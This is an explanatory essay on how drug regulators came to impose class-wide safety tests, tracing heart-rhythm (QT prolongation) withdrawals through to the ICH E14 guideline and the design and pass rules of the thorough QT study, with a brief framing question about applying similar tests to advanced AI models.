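# Class-wide drug testing requirements: how problems in several companies' products became tests for all, and whether AI models could be treated the same way

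## How a drug regulator can make one test binding on every company

A class-wide testing requirement is a regulator's demand that every company with a certain kind of drug run the same test, whether or not that company's own drug has harmed anyone. Regulators have made such demands after the same harm turned up in several companies' products and nobody could tell from the existing data which other products shared it. In 2005 regulators and drug makers from several parts of the world agreed on a guideline under which nearly every new drug would be tested for effects on heart rhythm. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the makers of new diabetes drugs for evidence about heart attacks and strokes. Neither document was legally binding, but companies followed both because regulators decide which drugs can be sold. Whether a public body could make a similar demand of every advanced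 AI model depends partly on whether it has comparable power.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, *P.L. 75–717* (1938), bars anyone from selling a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval. The same section lets the agency withdraw an approval if later evidence shows the drug is unsafe. The company that develops a drug and applies to sell it is called the sponsor. After laboratory and animal tests, the sponsor sends the FDA the results and its plans for human trials. FDA reviewers then have 30 days to let the trials begin or block them with a "clinical hold".

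Human trials run in three phases, and the FDA gives rough numbers for them in *Step 3*, its public guide to clinical research. In phase 1, 20 to 100 volunteers take the drug to find what dose the body tolerates. Phase 2 enrolls up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 enrolls 300 to 3,000 and lasts one to four years, and in it the sponsor tries to show that the drug works. Roughly 70% of drugs pass phase 1, a third of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30% of those pass phase 3, so about six or seven drugs in a hundred pass all three. The sponsor then files its application, and FDA teams review the data and decide whether to approve the drug. By this stage, the company has a great deal to lose if the FDA refuses.

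The FDA looks for signals both before and after approval. A signal is evidence, short of proof, that a product may cause a particular harm. The agency's *Guidance for Industry* on monitoring drugs describes it as a concern about more adverse events than expected with the product's use. A single well-documented case can be enough, for instance if the event very rarely occurs without the drug, or if the patient's symptoms returned when they took it again. Adverse events with other drugs in the same pharmacologic class also count, so one company's product can raise a signal about another's.

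### Why one company often cannot see a rare harm

Phase 3 trials supply most of the safety data on a new drug, but they are too small to reveal rare harms. In FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), an international guideline on long-term drugs for non-life-threatening conditions, regulators expected about 1,500 people to have taken a drug before approval. They said they did not expect such trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

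If a drug causes some harm in a fraction p of patients, the probability that n patients take it without a single case is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls as p rises, so when no case has occurred, statisticians take the value of p at which it reaches 5% as the upper limit on the risk (the 95% upper bound). Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula, for n above 30, as a reminder to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death.

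So seeing no case in 3,000 patients rules out only risks above 1 in 1,000. By the same equation, a company needs about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000.

| Patients treated | Largest risk still compatible with no case | Chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-10,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | 1 in 111 | 3% |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 14% |
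| 1,787 | 1 in 600 | 16% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

Two of these rows come from actual practice. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) covers the 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median medicine had been given to 1,787 people before approval, or to 333 if it was an "orphan" medicine for a rare disease. These counts slightly overstate the evidence because they include everyone who took even a single dose, including healthy volunteers. The median for all medicines has fallen from about 1,900 in 2011 to mostly below 900 since 2017.

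A single case also doesn't show that the drug caused the harm. One sudden death among 3,000 middle-aged patients could easily be chance. If the harm is common, such as heart attacks in people already at high risk, counting cases among treated patients can't show whether the drug is responsible, and the sponsor has to compare treated and untreated patients in a trial large enough to detect a difference.

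If ten companies each test a related drug on 3,000 people, and each drug kills 1 patient in 10,000, about seven of the companies will see no death from their drug. The others will mostly see one, which each will have good reason to call bad luck. Across all 30,000 patients there will be about three such deaths, and only a regulator that holds all ten files is in a position to notice them. Pooling the files this way works only if the ten drugs share the risk. If two are dangerous and eight are harmless, pooling hides the difference, and the regulator cannot know which situation it is in without more data from each company. FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) already asked sponsors to target problems that they might suspect "because of effects of related drugs", and a class-wide requirement turns that general advice into a specific test.

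### From a letter to a regulation

The FDA's least forceful option is to tell one company, in a letter or meeting, what evidence it expects. FDA staff do this regularly, and companies are free to disregard the suggestions. The agency can extend a request to a whole class of drugs by sending the same letter to every company with a similar drug.

Agencies issue guidance, general statements short of binding regulations, to advise the public how they plan to use their discretion or read the law. In *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo* (2018), Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, defended guidance to Congress mainly as a way to make agencies more transparent. Under the FDA's regulation on guidance (2019 edition), guidance documents bind neither the public nor the agency, and a sponsor may take another approach if it satisfies the statute and regulations. The word "should" in an FDA guidance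 marks only a recommendation.

An ICH guideline carries more weight than guidance the FDA writes alone, but it is no more binding in American law. ICH is the body in which drug regulators and the industry agree on common testing guidelines. An expert working group drafts the text, the regulators consult on it, and at "Step 4" the steering committee endorses a final version and recommends that the member regulators adopt it. The FDA then publishes it as non-binding guidance. Its reach is wider because a sponsor will face the same test in Europe and Japan. The procedure suits settled questions better than open ones. In FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2017), a set of answers to questions about the heart-rhythm guideline, the regulators conceded that ICH is generally a poor forum for validating new technology.

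An FDA order for a postmarketing study is binding, unlike the agency's advice. Until 2007 the FDA could compel research on a drug already on sale in only a few situations, such as studies in children that it had allowed a sponsor to defer. Otherwise it relied on commitments agreed with the company. Congress changed this with section 505(o)(3) of the drug law, in force since March 2008. The FDA may now order a study to assess a known serious risk, to assess signals of a serious risk, or to look for an unexpected serious risk when data suggest there could be one. According to FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2011), the agency can also specify how the company must do the study.

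Before the FDA can order a study, it must find that adverse event reports and its surveillance system will not answer the question. Before it orders a clinical trial, in which the investigators decide who gets the drug, it must find that a less demanding study would not be enough. If the drug is already on sale, the FDA also needs new safety information. That information, and the scientific case for the order, may come from chemically or pharmacologically related drugs, so the agency can use the power across a class. Each order covers one applicant's product, so in practice the agency issues a batch of parallel orders. The power does not cover generic copies.

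A formal regulation has the most force, binding both the FDA and every company. To make one, the FDA must publish a proposal, take public comments and answer them in the final text. Congress required more in some fields. Until 2007, for example, the agency had to offer a public hearing before making rules on prescription drug advertising. The law article *Governance by the Backdoor* describes such requirements as a source of frustrating delays.

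### Why companies follow documents that do not bind them

*Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), the fullest study of the question, found that guidance can be a strong way to get a reluctant industry to run a test, despite its weak legal force. Parrillo interviewed 135 people in government, industry and campaigning organisations across eight fields of regulation for the study, and drug approval was his classic example of guidance that companies dare not ignore.

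Parrillo traces the pressure to follow agency guidance to four features that a system of advance permission can have. Permission may matter enormously to the company, and for a drug maker it can decide survival. The company may be unsure what will satisfy the agency. A failed application may be expensive to repeat, since the sponsor may have to run the trials again. And the agency may be able to take its time while a competitor gets to market. All four hold at the FDA. A former senior official there told Parrillo that the two rules for getting a drug approved are "first, find out what FDA wants" and then "do it and don't argue". Another former official said that when a sponsor asks to do something different, the agency will often reply that it may, but that the matter will be "a review issue", so the company may pay for a study before learning whether it counts. According to a trade association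 official, companies seeking approval almost always follow even draft guidance.

The evidence comes from interviews and includes no count of applications that departed from guidance and succeeded. Still, Parrillo heard the same account from industry lawyers, former regulators and Public Citizen, a consumer group that monitors the FDA and has little sympathy for drug companies. The Public Citizen advocates added that compliance becomes a serious problem after approval. A pesticide regulator described a similar reversal, in which the manufacturer does whatever the office asks before registration but can say "thanks, we're not interested" afterwards. Section 505(o)(3) matters because it gives the FDA legal power over companies after approval, when its practical leverage weakens.

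Critics object that if companies must in practice obey guidance, the agency has made a rule without following the required procedure. The Administrative Procedure Act, the statute on how US agencies make rules, lets the people a rule will bind comment on it first. Robert Anthony, the legal scholar who pressed this argument hardest in the 1990s, suspected that agencies often avoided the procedure on purpose. Parrillo accepts that the pressure on companies is real and that officials are sometimes rigid, but he attributes most of the pressure to the structure of the approval process, which Congress created. To remove the pressure entirely, officials would have to stop publishing guidance, and sponsors would then have to guess what the agency will accept.

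Defenders of guidance are partly right that it is quicker than a regulation and leaves room for alternatives. The FDA's guidance on premarket risk was not especially fast. It took almost two years, from a public workshop in April 2003 to the final text in March 2005, with a draft and a comment period in between. The room for alternatives is also limited. Erika Lietzan, a public member of the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, wrote in *Comment from Public Member Erika Lietzan* (2020) that FDA staff are "somewhat bound" by guidance, because the agency's lawyers use the regulation to force a review of decisions that deviate from guidance.

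Exemptions from a class-wide test create a further difficulty, because a company that gets one has an advantage over its rivals, who will protest or ask for the same. Parrillo proposes that the agency give written reasons for each departure and then extend it to every similar case, though he admits that this takes staff time that agencies often lack. When officials refuse all departures simply because they believe the guidance is right, he thinks they should make a regulation instead. That seems right to me in principle, but the courts are unlikely to enforce it. Judges mostly search the text for words like "shall", and Parrillo found only one case in which a court clearly struck down guidance solely because the agency applied it rigidly.

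### A test for the class or a label for the class

Regulators can also treat similar drugs alike by putting the same warning on all of them. The FDA can order changes to safety labelling under a neighbouring provision, section 505(o)(4), and its *Safety Labeling Changes* includes a procedure for doing this across a drug class. A class label is cheap and quick, and it informs doctors immediately. But it applies what is known about some drugs in the class to all of them, and it produces no evidence that could show a particular drug is harmless.

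A class test produces new information about each product, but it takes time and money, and patients go without a clear answer while it runs. The FDA can order a study when it believes a risk is serious but does not know enough to say what the label should contain.

### Six questions for each case

The drug cases differ a good deal in their details, and the same six questions make them comparable:

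1. What was the signal, and in whose products did it appear?
2. How did the regulator draw the class, and what did it assume the members had in common?
3. What test did each company have to run, and did it count the harm itself or a surrogate measure, something easier to measure that stands in for the harm?
4. What was the pass mark? No trial can show that a risk is zero, as the 3/n rule makes plain, so the regulator has to choose how large a risk a company must rule out.
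5. Which instrument did the regulator use, and what hold did it have over companies that might refuse?
6. Did the regulator later revise the requirement or end it, and on what evidence?

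## How deaths from heart-rhythm disturbance led to a test for nearly every new drug

The QT interval is the time on a heart tracing from the start of the heartbeat's electrical discharge to the end of its recovery. It shortens as the heart speeds up, so researchers convert it to the value they would expect at 60 beats a minute, called the QTc. A drug that lengthens the interval too far can set off torsade de pointes, a fast rhythm in which the peaks of the tracing seem to twist around the baseline. According to *Mechanisms, Risk Factors, and Management of Acquired Long QT Syndrome*, the French cardiologist Dessertenne described this rhythm in 1966 in an elderly woman with fainting attacks. An episode usually stops by itself, but it can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart no longer pumps blood. Death this way leaves no sign of its cause, so doctors may never suspect a drug.

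Cardiologists long took a lengthened QT interval as a sign that a heart-rhythm drug was working. *Dealing with Global Safety Issues* (Stockbridge, Morganroth and colleagues, 2013) traced how regulators came to treat it as a danger in drugs for all kinds of illness. Norman Stockbridge and his coauthor Christine Garnett worked at the FDA. Rashmi Shah, another coauthor, had led the European Union's side in negotiating the guideline, and Joel Morganroth advised a company that sells heart-safety services to drug makers.

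### Separate warnings about separate drugs

In 1951 doctors published a series of 168 patients with long QT intervals, and the only drug among the causes was quinidine, a heart-rhythm medicine. In 1964 Kelly and colleagues described heart tracings like those seen with quinidine in 28 patients taking thioridazine, an antipsychotic on sale since 1958, and two deaths at high doses. *Two Sudden and Unexpected Deaths of Patients with Schizophrenia* reports that the manufacturer learned of the deaths before publication and consulted two researchers, Ban and St. Jean, who compared the drug with two other antipsychotics. Tracings became abnormal in all six patients on thioridazine, three of six on chlorpromazine and one of six on trifluoperazine. The comparison was small, but it suggested that drugs for the same illness could differ considerably in this effect. Ban could not persuade the company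 that the effect mattered to patients, and the company left its prescribing information unchanged. Thioridazine stayed on the market until 2005.

Until the late 1970s most of the suspect drugs treated disabling psychiatric illness, and a small risk of sudden death could seem acceptable. Reports then appeared about drugs for angina, the chest pain of heart disease. Between 1988 and 1991 three drugs were withdrawn from the British and other European markets: prenylamine and lidoflazine, both for angina, and terodiline, for urinary incontinence. The FDA had approved none of them, so it had no files of its own on these first three withdrawals.

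The case that alarmed American doctors involved terfenadine, a hay fever drug and one of the first antihistamines that did not make people sleepy. *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development* recounts that in the autumn of 1989, physicians at the National Naval Medical Center in Bethesda, Maryland, recognised torsade in a patient who was taking it. Reports accumulated, and the FDA eventually asked the manufacturer to withdraw the drug. By then the agency had approved a safer alternative, fexofenadine, according to *Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect*. About a year later Johnson & Johnson withdrew astemizole, another hay fever drug, from the world market.

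For five of these drugs, Stockbridge and colleagues give the year someone first noticed the risk and the year of withdrawal. The last column is the difference in years.

| Drug | Used for | Approved | Risk first noticed | Withdrawn | Years from notice to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prenylamine | Angina | 1960s | 1971 | 1988 | 17 |
| Terodiline | Urinary incontinence | 1986 | 1988 | 1991 | 3 |
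| Terfenadine | Hay fever | 1982 | 1989 | 1998 | 9 |
| Astemizole | Hay fever | 1983 | 1986 | 1999 | 13 |
| Cisapride | Slow emptying of the stomach | 1988 | 1993 | 2000 | 7 |

In four of the five cases the drug stayed on sale for at least seven years after the first warning, so late detection was only part of the problem. Some other drugs left the market sooner, including the antibiotic grepafloxacin and the antipsychotic sertindole, each after two years. Sertindole returned after regulators reassessed it.

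Manufacturers and regulators withdrew 38 drugs worldwide between 1990 and March 2006, and Stockbridge and colleagues attribute 10 of those withdrawals to QT prolongation or torsade. Only liver damage led to more, with 14. The 10 include dofetilide, a heart-rhythm drug that lengthens the QT interval by design and never reached European pharmacies, so nine is the fairer count of unexpected cases.

Reports to the FDA rose over the same period. Fung and colleagues searched the agency's database for 1969 to 1998 and found 2,194 cases of QT prolongation or torsade, 92.8% of them from the last ten years of that span. About one case in ten was fatal. Part of the rise must be due to greater awareness, because doctors often report old cases once they have heard of a link.

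Cisapride, which speeds the emptying of the stomach, alarmed regulators most. The FDA had 12 reports of long QT intervals or related rhythm disturbances in cisapride patients by January 1995, 131 by June 1997, 273 by May 1998 and 341 by January 2000. Eighty of the 341 patients died. Doctors report perhaps 10 to 20% of such reactions, and at that rate the true number of cases would have been between 1,700 and 3,400. The rate of reports in the United States was about ten times the rate in Europe. The FDA had approved a maximum daily dose of 80 mg, twice the European limit, but the dose can explain only part of the gap. Among patients with serious rhythm disturbances, only 28.7% in the United States and 14.2% in Europe had taken more than 40 mg a day.

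### The potassium channel the drugs had in common

After each beat, heart muscle cells recover by letting potassium out through channels in their membranes. Most of the potassium that ends the beat leaves in a current called IKr. The main component of the channel that carries this current is a protein called hERG, which researchers first described in 1994. A drug that blocks the channel slows the outflow of potassium, so recovery takes longer and the QT interval lengthens. People who inherit certain faults in the hERG gene have long QT intervals without taking any drug, which is good evidence that the channel itself is responsible.

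The vast majority of drugs that lengthen the QT interval block hERG. None of the withdrawn hay fever, stomach or psychiatric drugs needed to block it to work. Levomethadyl and propoxyphene act on opioid receptors and sertindole acts on dopamine and serotonin receptors, but *Toward a broader view of mechanisms of drug cardiotoxicity* lists inhibition of IKr as a side effect of all three. Knowing which disease a drug treats therefore helps very little in predicting whether it will lengthen the QT interval.

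Chemical resemblance is also an unreliable guide. Terfenadine blocks the channel, but fexofenadine, which the body makes from terfenadine, does not. If the FDA had looked only at antihistamines, it would have suspected fexofenadine, which is safe, and missed cisapride.

In the 18 months to November 1999, one large pharmaceutical company found that 11 of its new compounds affected the QT interval, which it put at 10% of its candidates. The compounds came from a range of chemical and therapeutic classes, and the company had not intended any of them to act on ion channels. This is only one company's figure, but if it is anywhere near typical, regulators had reason to ask whether each new drug affected the QT interval.

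The channel also made an early test possible. Torsade is too rare to show up reliably before approval, but a lengthened QT interval is much easier to find because it depends on the drug's concentration in the blood, which a company can deliberately raise in a small group of volunteers. Concentrations also rise by accident, because many common medicines inhibit CYP3A4, an enzyme that breaks down both terfenadine and cisapride. Of the 341 cisapride patients, 126 had also taken one of these inhibitors.

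A drug that blocks the hERG channel does not necessarily cause a fatal arrhythmia. Verapamil and ranolazine both block hERG and lengthen the QT interval, but they do not appear to cause torsade, because they also act on calcium or sodium currents. Drugs that lengthen the interval equally do not always carry equal risk. Stockbridge and colleagues argue that a long QT interval invariably precedes torsade, so it is sensible to check for one, though QT is a poor way to rank drugs by danger. The mechanism therefore justified testing almost every drug, but not rejecting every drug that failed the test.

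### From a meeting in Philadelphia to an international guideline

Shortly before the FDA approved cisapride in 1993, academics, FDA physicians and industry scientists met in Philadelphia, probably for the first time, to discuss drugs that lengthen the QT interval. They were still debating whether this effect was good or bad for patients. They found too little evidence of benefit and concluded that it had to count against a drug. Two FDA officials, Lipicky and Botstein, stressed the need to study how the effect grew with dose and to identify patients whose bodies cleared a drug slowly. The debate largely ended in November 1994, when researchers stopped the SWORD trial early because more patients were dying on d-sotalol, which acts only by lengthening the QT interval, than on placebo.

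The first regulatory document came from Europe, prompted in part by a disagreement among regulators. In 1995 and 1996 the British authority approved sertindole and mizolastine, a new antihistamine, although both had lengthened the QT interval in a small number of trial patients. Sertindole lengthened it markedly, by more than 20 milliseconds, and mizolastine modestly. Neither had caused torsade in trials. Other European Union member states weighed the same evidence quite differently, and the Union's drug committee, the Committee for Proprietary Medicinal Products, wanted a common approach. In December 1997 it advised companies to study a drug's electrical effects in the laboratory before the first human trial, and to have experienced cardiologists read trial participants' heart tracings. At the same meeting it adopted its first guidance on drug interactions.

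Health Canada followed with a consultation draft in March 2001. Its officials wrote that a lengthened QT interval could be grounds for refusing a drug even if nobody had suffered a rhythm disturbance, and that a company's failure to investigate could also delay or block approval. A drug that lengthened the interval at ordinary doses should go forward only if it treated a serious disease, helped patients for whom other drugs had failed, or had no safer substitute. Stockbridge and colleagues could not establish why the draft was so firm. One reason may be that critics had accused Health Canada of doing too little about cisapride beyond publishing warnings in its newsletter.

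FDA scientists completed a detailed internal draft in September 1999, but the agency did not issue it as guidance, and its main points were not published until 2002. In November 2001, FDA officials called a meeting with industry and academics and asked for better heart tracings in digital form, which reviewers could check for themselves.

A year later the FDA and Health Canada published a joint concept paper, *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2002), "proarrhythmic" meaning liable to cause rhythm disturbances. They named terfenadine, cisapride, astemizole and grepafloxacin as drugs that had left the market, and proposed recommendations for new drugs "having systemic bioavailability", meaning those that reach the bloodstream. Coverage no longer depended on a drug's use or its resemblance to other drugs, only on whether it could reach the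 heart. The agencies treated heart-rhythm drugs separately because some are meant to lengthen the interval. Drugs already on sale were covered mainly when a company wanted approval for a new dose or route that raised the concentration in the blood.

The agencies also wanted every drug in the class to have a thorough evaluation in phase 1, whatever the laboratory studies had found. They explained that even drugs known to provoke torsade rarely produce a recorded case in trials, so the absence of cases is weak evidence that a drug is safe. They repeated the Canadian warning that a company that did not test might have its approval delayed or denied. The document was marked "for discussion purposes only", but companies preparing applications were unlikely to overlook the warning.

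Some companies ran dedicated heart-tracing studies before the rule was final. Novartis ran one in 2002 on darifenacin, a bladder drug, with a design that later became the standard. Studies of vardenafil, for erectile dysfunction, and alfuzosin, for an enlarged prostate, followed at about the same time, and FDA advisers discussed both at a hearing in May 2003. These companies helped shape the rule by showing that such studies were feasible.

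The ICH had been working on a laboratory guideline, S7B, since May 2001. It received the concept paper in February 2003 and set up a second group to write a clinical guideline, E14. The groups worked in parallel, and the ICH adopted both guidelines on 12 May 2005. E14 took about two years, instead of the usual three to four. Of more than 60 ICH guidelines, only S7B and E14 dealt with one specific harm.

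The FDA published E14 as non-binding guidance in October 2005. The European Union issued its version in November 2005, and according to Health Canada's *Guide for the Analysis and Review of QT/QTc Interval Data*, Canada adopted both guidelines on 5 April 2006. Japan did not put E14 into effect until 2010, so for several years companies developing drugs for worldwide use faced a common guideline that had taken effect in some markets but not others.

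### Who objected, and what changed

The European paper of 1997 caused considerable bitterness among companies and clinical researchers, mostly because trials would need many more heart tracings and much more work to analyse them. The company with 11 affected compounds dropped eight and slowed work on the other three, and it attributed this directly to the paper. Nobody knows how many of the eight would have been useful medicines. Other researchers later reported that many companies were abandoning compounds early after a worrying laboratory result, because they feared regulatory difficulties. Screening out every hERG blocker would also have eliminated verapamil and ranolazine.

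Some academics wanted stricter rules than regulators adopted. A 1998 editorial noted that almost every week another drug was linked to torsade, and suggested that authorities might one day require new molecules to be free of potassium-channel block before approval. Under E14, a positive result instead leads to more heart monitoring in later trials, and the approval decision still depends on the drug's benefits. Drugs for serious diseases, including the cancer drugs nilotinib and vandetanib, have since been approved with prominent QT warnings.

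Industry's opposition softened once companies accepted how large the problem was. In 1999 the American trade association, PhRMA, formed a joint task force with the FDA to look for a laboratory threshold that would predict the risk. Companies surveyed one another's testing practices and paid for an independent academic task force, which reported in 2002. Japanese companies and laboratories tested 22 drugs with known effects to see how well laboratory and animal methods identified the dangerous ones. Much of this work served industry's interest in a cheaper screen that might exempt a drug from the clinical study, but it also improved the evidence for everybody.

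The main dispute at the ICH became whether a laboratory screen could do that. In June 2004 the negotiators issued a new draft, FDA's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2004), which called for a single dedicated trial, the "thorough QT/QTc study", typically in healthy volunteers. A clean result in that trial would almost always settle the matter, whatever the laboratory had found. The 2002 concept paper had given laboratory findings more weight, calling for intensive monitoring in phase 2 after a worrying laboratory result even if phase 1 had shown nothing.

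The negotiators could not agree on the reverse case, in which the laboratory studies find no sign of risk and the company wants to skip the trial. They called the question "controversial" and let regions differ. Regulators who did not trust laboratory data to rule out a risk would want the trial in almost all cases, and others could modify the recommendation. The companion laboratory guideline, FDA's *The Nonclinical Evaluation of the Potential for Delayed Ventricular Repolarization* (2004), has the same date, but neither final guideline refers to the other's strategy. The guidelines therefore did not settle whether a company with clean laboratory results had to pay for the trial.

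The comment period on the drafts closed in December, but the FDA reopened it until mid-February at the request of the drug maker Wyeth, according to The Pink Sheet Daily's *QT Prolongation Draft Guidance Urges Single Clinical Trial For Evaluation*. The negotiators had specifically asked for views on the draft's limit, which required a company to rule out an average effect above 8 milliseconds. The limit had become 10 milliseconds by the time Australia's regulator adopted the guideline, according to TGA's *Clinical efficacy and safety*.

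Complaints continued after the guideline was adopted. Kleiman, Shah and Morganroth (2013) wrote in *Replacing the thorough QT study* that it had caused "considerable dissatisfaction" at all levels, and two of the three had also helped write the history of how it came about. European companies were still raising the question of laboratory evidence fifteen years after adoption, when their trade association, EFPIA, welcomed a proposal to let laboratory work influence the clinical assessment in its *Submission of comments on ICH guideline E14/S7B* (2020).

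### Nobody's job

Reports came in, regulators issued drafts, scientists improved the methods, and an international body agreed on a common test. Stockbridge and colleagues say this sequence only looks planned. In their account, a few people saw what needed doing and did it, with little discussion among themselves. No agency or person was responsible for the whole process. Each step had its own local cause, such as the British approvals that led to the European paper, and an FDA draft remained unpublished while Health Canada wrote its own.

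The dates support them. Seventeen years passed between the withdrawal of prenylamine and the adoption of E14, but the ICH group spent little more than two of those years writing it. Most of the delay came before anyone asked an international body to act on clinical testing. By 1994, regulators knew that the QT interval could signal a lethal effect, and researchers had described the channel, but cisapride stayed on sale until 2000.

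It is harder to say what coordination would have changed. A central body might well have compared the European withdrawals with the American reports sooner, and asked for tests of terfenadine and cisapride in combination with drugs that slow their breakdown. It couldn't have settled the dispute over laboratory evidence, because the necessary data did not exist. It also wouldn't have removed the ordinary reluctance to withdraw a drug that many patients find useful.

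Stockbridge and colleagues still thought the response had worked reasonably well. By 2013, no non-cardiac drug approved after the European paper had been withdrawn because of its effect on the QT interval. But they cautioned that regulators might be reluctant to withdraw a recent drug because doing so would reflect badly on their own guidance, and that the risk of an older drug, pimozide, had taken 17 years to come to light. Reports of torsade to the FDA levelled off after about 2001 but did not fall, which they attributed mainly to older drugs still in use. The levelling began around the time cisapride left the market and about four years before E14, so the guideline can't have caused it.

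They were much less confident about the next crisis. They said of the job of watching for one, "It is no one's". They wanted one group of experts to monitor emerging hazards worldwide and another to recommend studies for companies to run, and they considered who might host these groups. The World Health Organization's drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala, Sweden, collects reports from 106 countries, but it gets them late, and most come from Europe and the United States, where the authorities could act sooner. CIOMS, a council founded by the WHO and UNESCO, has no legal authority, although regulators often take up its recommendations. The ICH can recruit the right experts for a particular problem, but somebody has to bring the problem to it. The FDA gained the power in 2008 to order studies of drugs already on sale, which helps once the agency has a signal, but this did not give anyone the task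 of comparing signals across countries.

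## The thorough QT study: what it measures, what it cost and what replaced it

In a thorough QT study, researchers give a new drug to healthy volunteers, record their heart tracings for hours afterwards, and check whether the QTc, normally about 400 milliseconds (ms), has lengthened by more than a few ms. They do not count deaths or cases of torsade. In *Update on the New ICH E14/S7B Q&As*, David Strauss, an FDA physician who led the international group that revised the rule in 2022, put the limit at about 2% of the QT interval and called the trial the most intensive and expensive study in clinical pharmacology.

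### Four treatments for each volunteer

The conventional design, as the FDA summarised it in 2017, is a crossover trial. Each volunteer receives four treatments in random order: the usual maximum dose of the new drug, a higher dose, a placebo, and a drug known to lengthen the QT interval. Volunteers wait between treatments until the previous drug has left the body. Comparing each person's results across treatments removes most of the effect of differences between people, so the sponsor needs fewer volunteers. If a drug stays in the body for a long time, sponsors use separate groups instead. Sponsors study drugs that are too toxic for healthy people, such as those that kill cancer cells, in patients where they can.

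The study includes the higher dose because patients can end up with far more drug in their blood than their doctors intended, as many cisapride patients did. Under the final 2005 guideline, *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential*, sponsors should test "substantial multiples" of the highest exposure they expect in patients, if volunteers can tolerate it. If other medicines slow the drug's breakdown, sponsors may instead give it with one of them.

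The QT interval varies through the day with posture, activity and meals, often by more than the effect the researchers are looking for, so they take about three tracings within a few minutes at each time point and average them. A few skilled readers measure the tracings without knowing whose they are, when they were recorded or which treatment the person had taken. The same reader measures all of a volunteer's tracings. A study with 50 volunteers, four treatments and ten time points would produce 6,000 tracings.

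Readers then have to correct for heart rate, and the choice of formula can decide the result. Bazett's formula divides the QT interval by the square root of RR, the time between beats in seconds. Fridericia's uses the cube root:

- Bazett: QTc = QT / RR^0.5
- Fridericia: QTc = QT / RR^0.33

Suppose a drug speeds the heart from 60 to 75 beats a minute and does nothing else, and that Fridericia's formula is exactly right for these volunteers. A QT interval of 400 ms before the dose would shorten to 371 ms after it. Fridericia's formula would still give a QTc of 400 ms, but Bazett's would give 415 ms. Judged by Bazett's formula, the drug would fail because of a 15 ms lengthening that never happened. In 2005 the regulators asked sponsors to submit both corrections, although they knew that Bazett's was inaccurate at high heart rates. They stopped asking for it in 2012.

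The fourth treatment, the positive control, is a drug known to prolong the QT interval, and it shows whether the study can detect such an effect. If staff record tracings at the wrong hours, or readers use a method that misses small changes, a drug that prolongs the interval can look harmless. The guideline doesn't prescribe a particular control, but sponsors normally use a single 400 mg dose of the antibiotic moxifloxacin. If the study doesn't detect moxifloxacin's effect, its failure to find one from the new drug is inconclusive.

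In 2008 the regulators set two conditions for the control. The lower bound of its effect must be above zero, and the results must show that the study could detect an effect of about 5 ms. Both conditions remain in FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026), the current set of answers to questions about the guideline. The control's effect should also have roughly its usual size and timing. Moxifloxacin is a little strong for a control. In three studies that researchers later reused for simulations, its peak effect was 8, 12.5 and 14 ms. If a control's effect is too large, reviewers can look at the hours away from the peak, when the effect is closer to 5 ms.

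Volunteers in these studies take an antibiotic even though they have no infection. According to *The Power of Phase I Studies to Detect Clinical Relevant QTc Prolongation*, this helped prompt the search for alternatives.

### The 10-millisecond rule

At each time point, the researchers subtract the average change in QTc on placebo from the average change on the drug. They take the largest of these differences as the drug's effect. Since it is only an estimate, they then work out how large the true effect could plausibly be:

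upper bound = estimated effect + 1.645 × standard error

The standard error describes how much the estimate would vary if the researchers repeated the study, and the multiplier 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound. Later documents refer to a two-sided 90% interval, which has the same upper end and so gives the same test. The drug passes if the upper bound is below 10 ms.

| Estimated effect | Standard error | Upper bound | Result |
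|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 2 ms | 7.3 ms | Passes |
| 7 ms | 2 ms | 10.3 ms | Fails |
| 7 ms | 1.5 ms | 9.5 ms | Passes |

The last two rows show the same estimate from a less precise study and a more precise one. Reducing the standard error from 2 ms to 1.5 ms takes about 1.8 times as many volunteers. A small QT study makes a company's own drug more likely to fail, which reverses the usual incentive in safety testing, where a small trial will probably miss rare deaths.

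The rule is strict for drugs near the threshold. If a drug's true effect is 5 ms and the standard error is 2 ms, it will fail about one time in five at a single time point. It will fail more often if the effect stays near 5 ms for several hours, because the largest of several noisy averages tends to overestimate the true effect.

The negotiators based the numbers on experience with earlier drugs. Drugs that lengthened the average QTc by about 5 ms or less did not appear to cause torsade, though the negotiators admitted that the risk might have been too small to detect. Between 5 and 20 ms the evidence was inconclusive, and some drugs in that range had caused rhythm disturbances. Above 20 ms the danger was substantially greater. With the bound at 10 ms, a drug that passes probably has a true average effect of no more than about 5 ms.

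Because an average can hide large reactions in a few people, sponsors also report how many participants exceed a QTc of 450, 480 or 500 ms, and how many show a rise of more than 30 or 60 ms.

### What follows a failure

A drug that fails has a "positive" study, and its sponsor normally has to record more heart tracings in later trials. The negotiators wrote that a positive result does not imply that the drug causes rhythm disturbances. In 2012 the regulators gave examples of how much monitoring should follow:

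| Result of the study | Heart monitoring in later trials |
|---|---|
| Passes at the normal dose; 10 to 20 ms at a higher dose that patients are unlikely to reach | Routine |
| Passes at the normal dose; 10 to 20 ms at a higher level that only an identifiable group will reach | Intensive for that group |
| The same, but nobody can tell in advance which patients will reach that level | Intensive throughout phase 3 |
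| Fails at the normal dose, with an average effect below 20 ms | Intensive throughout phase 3 |
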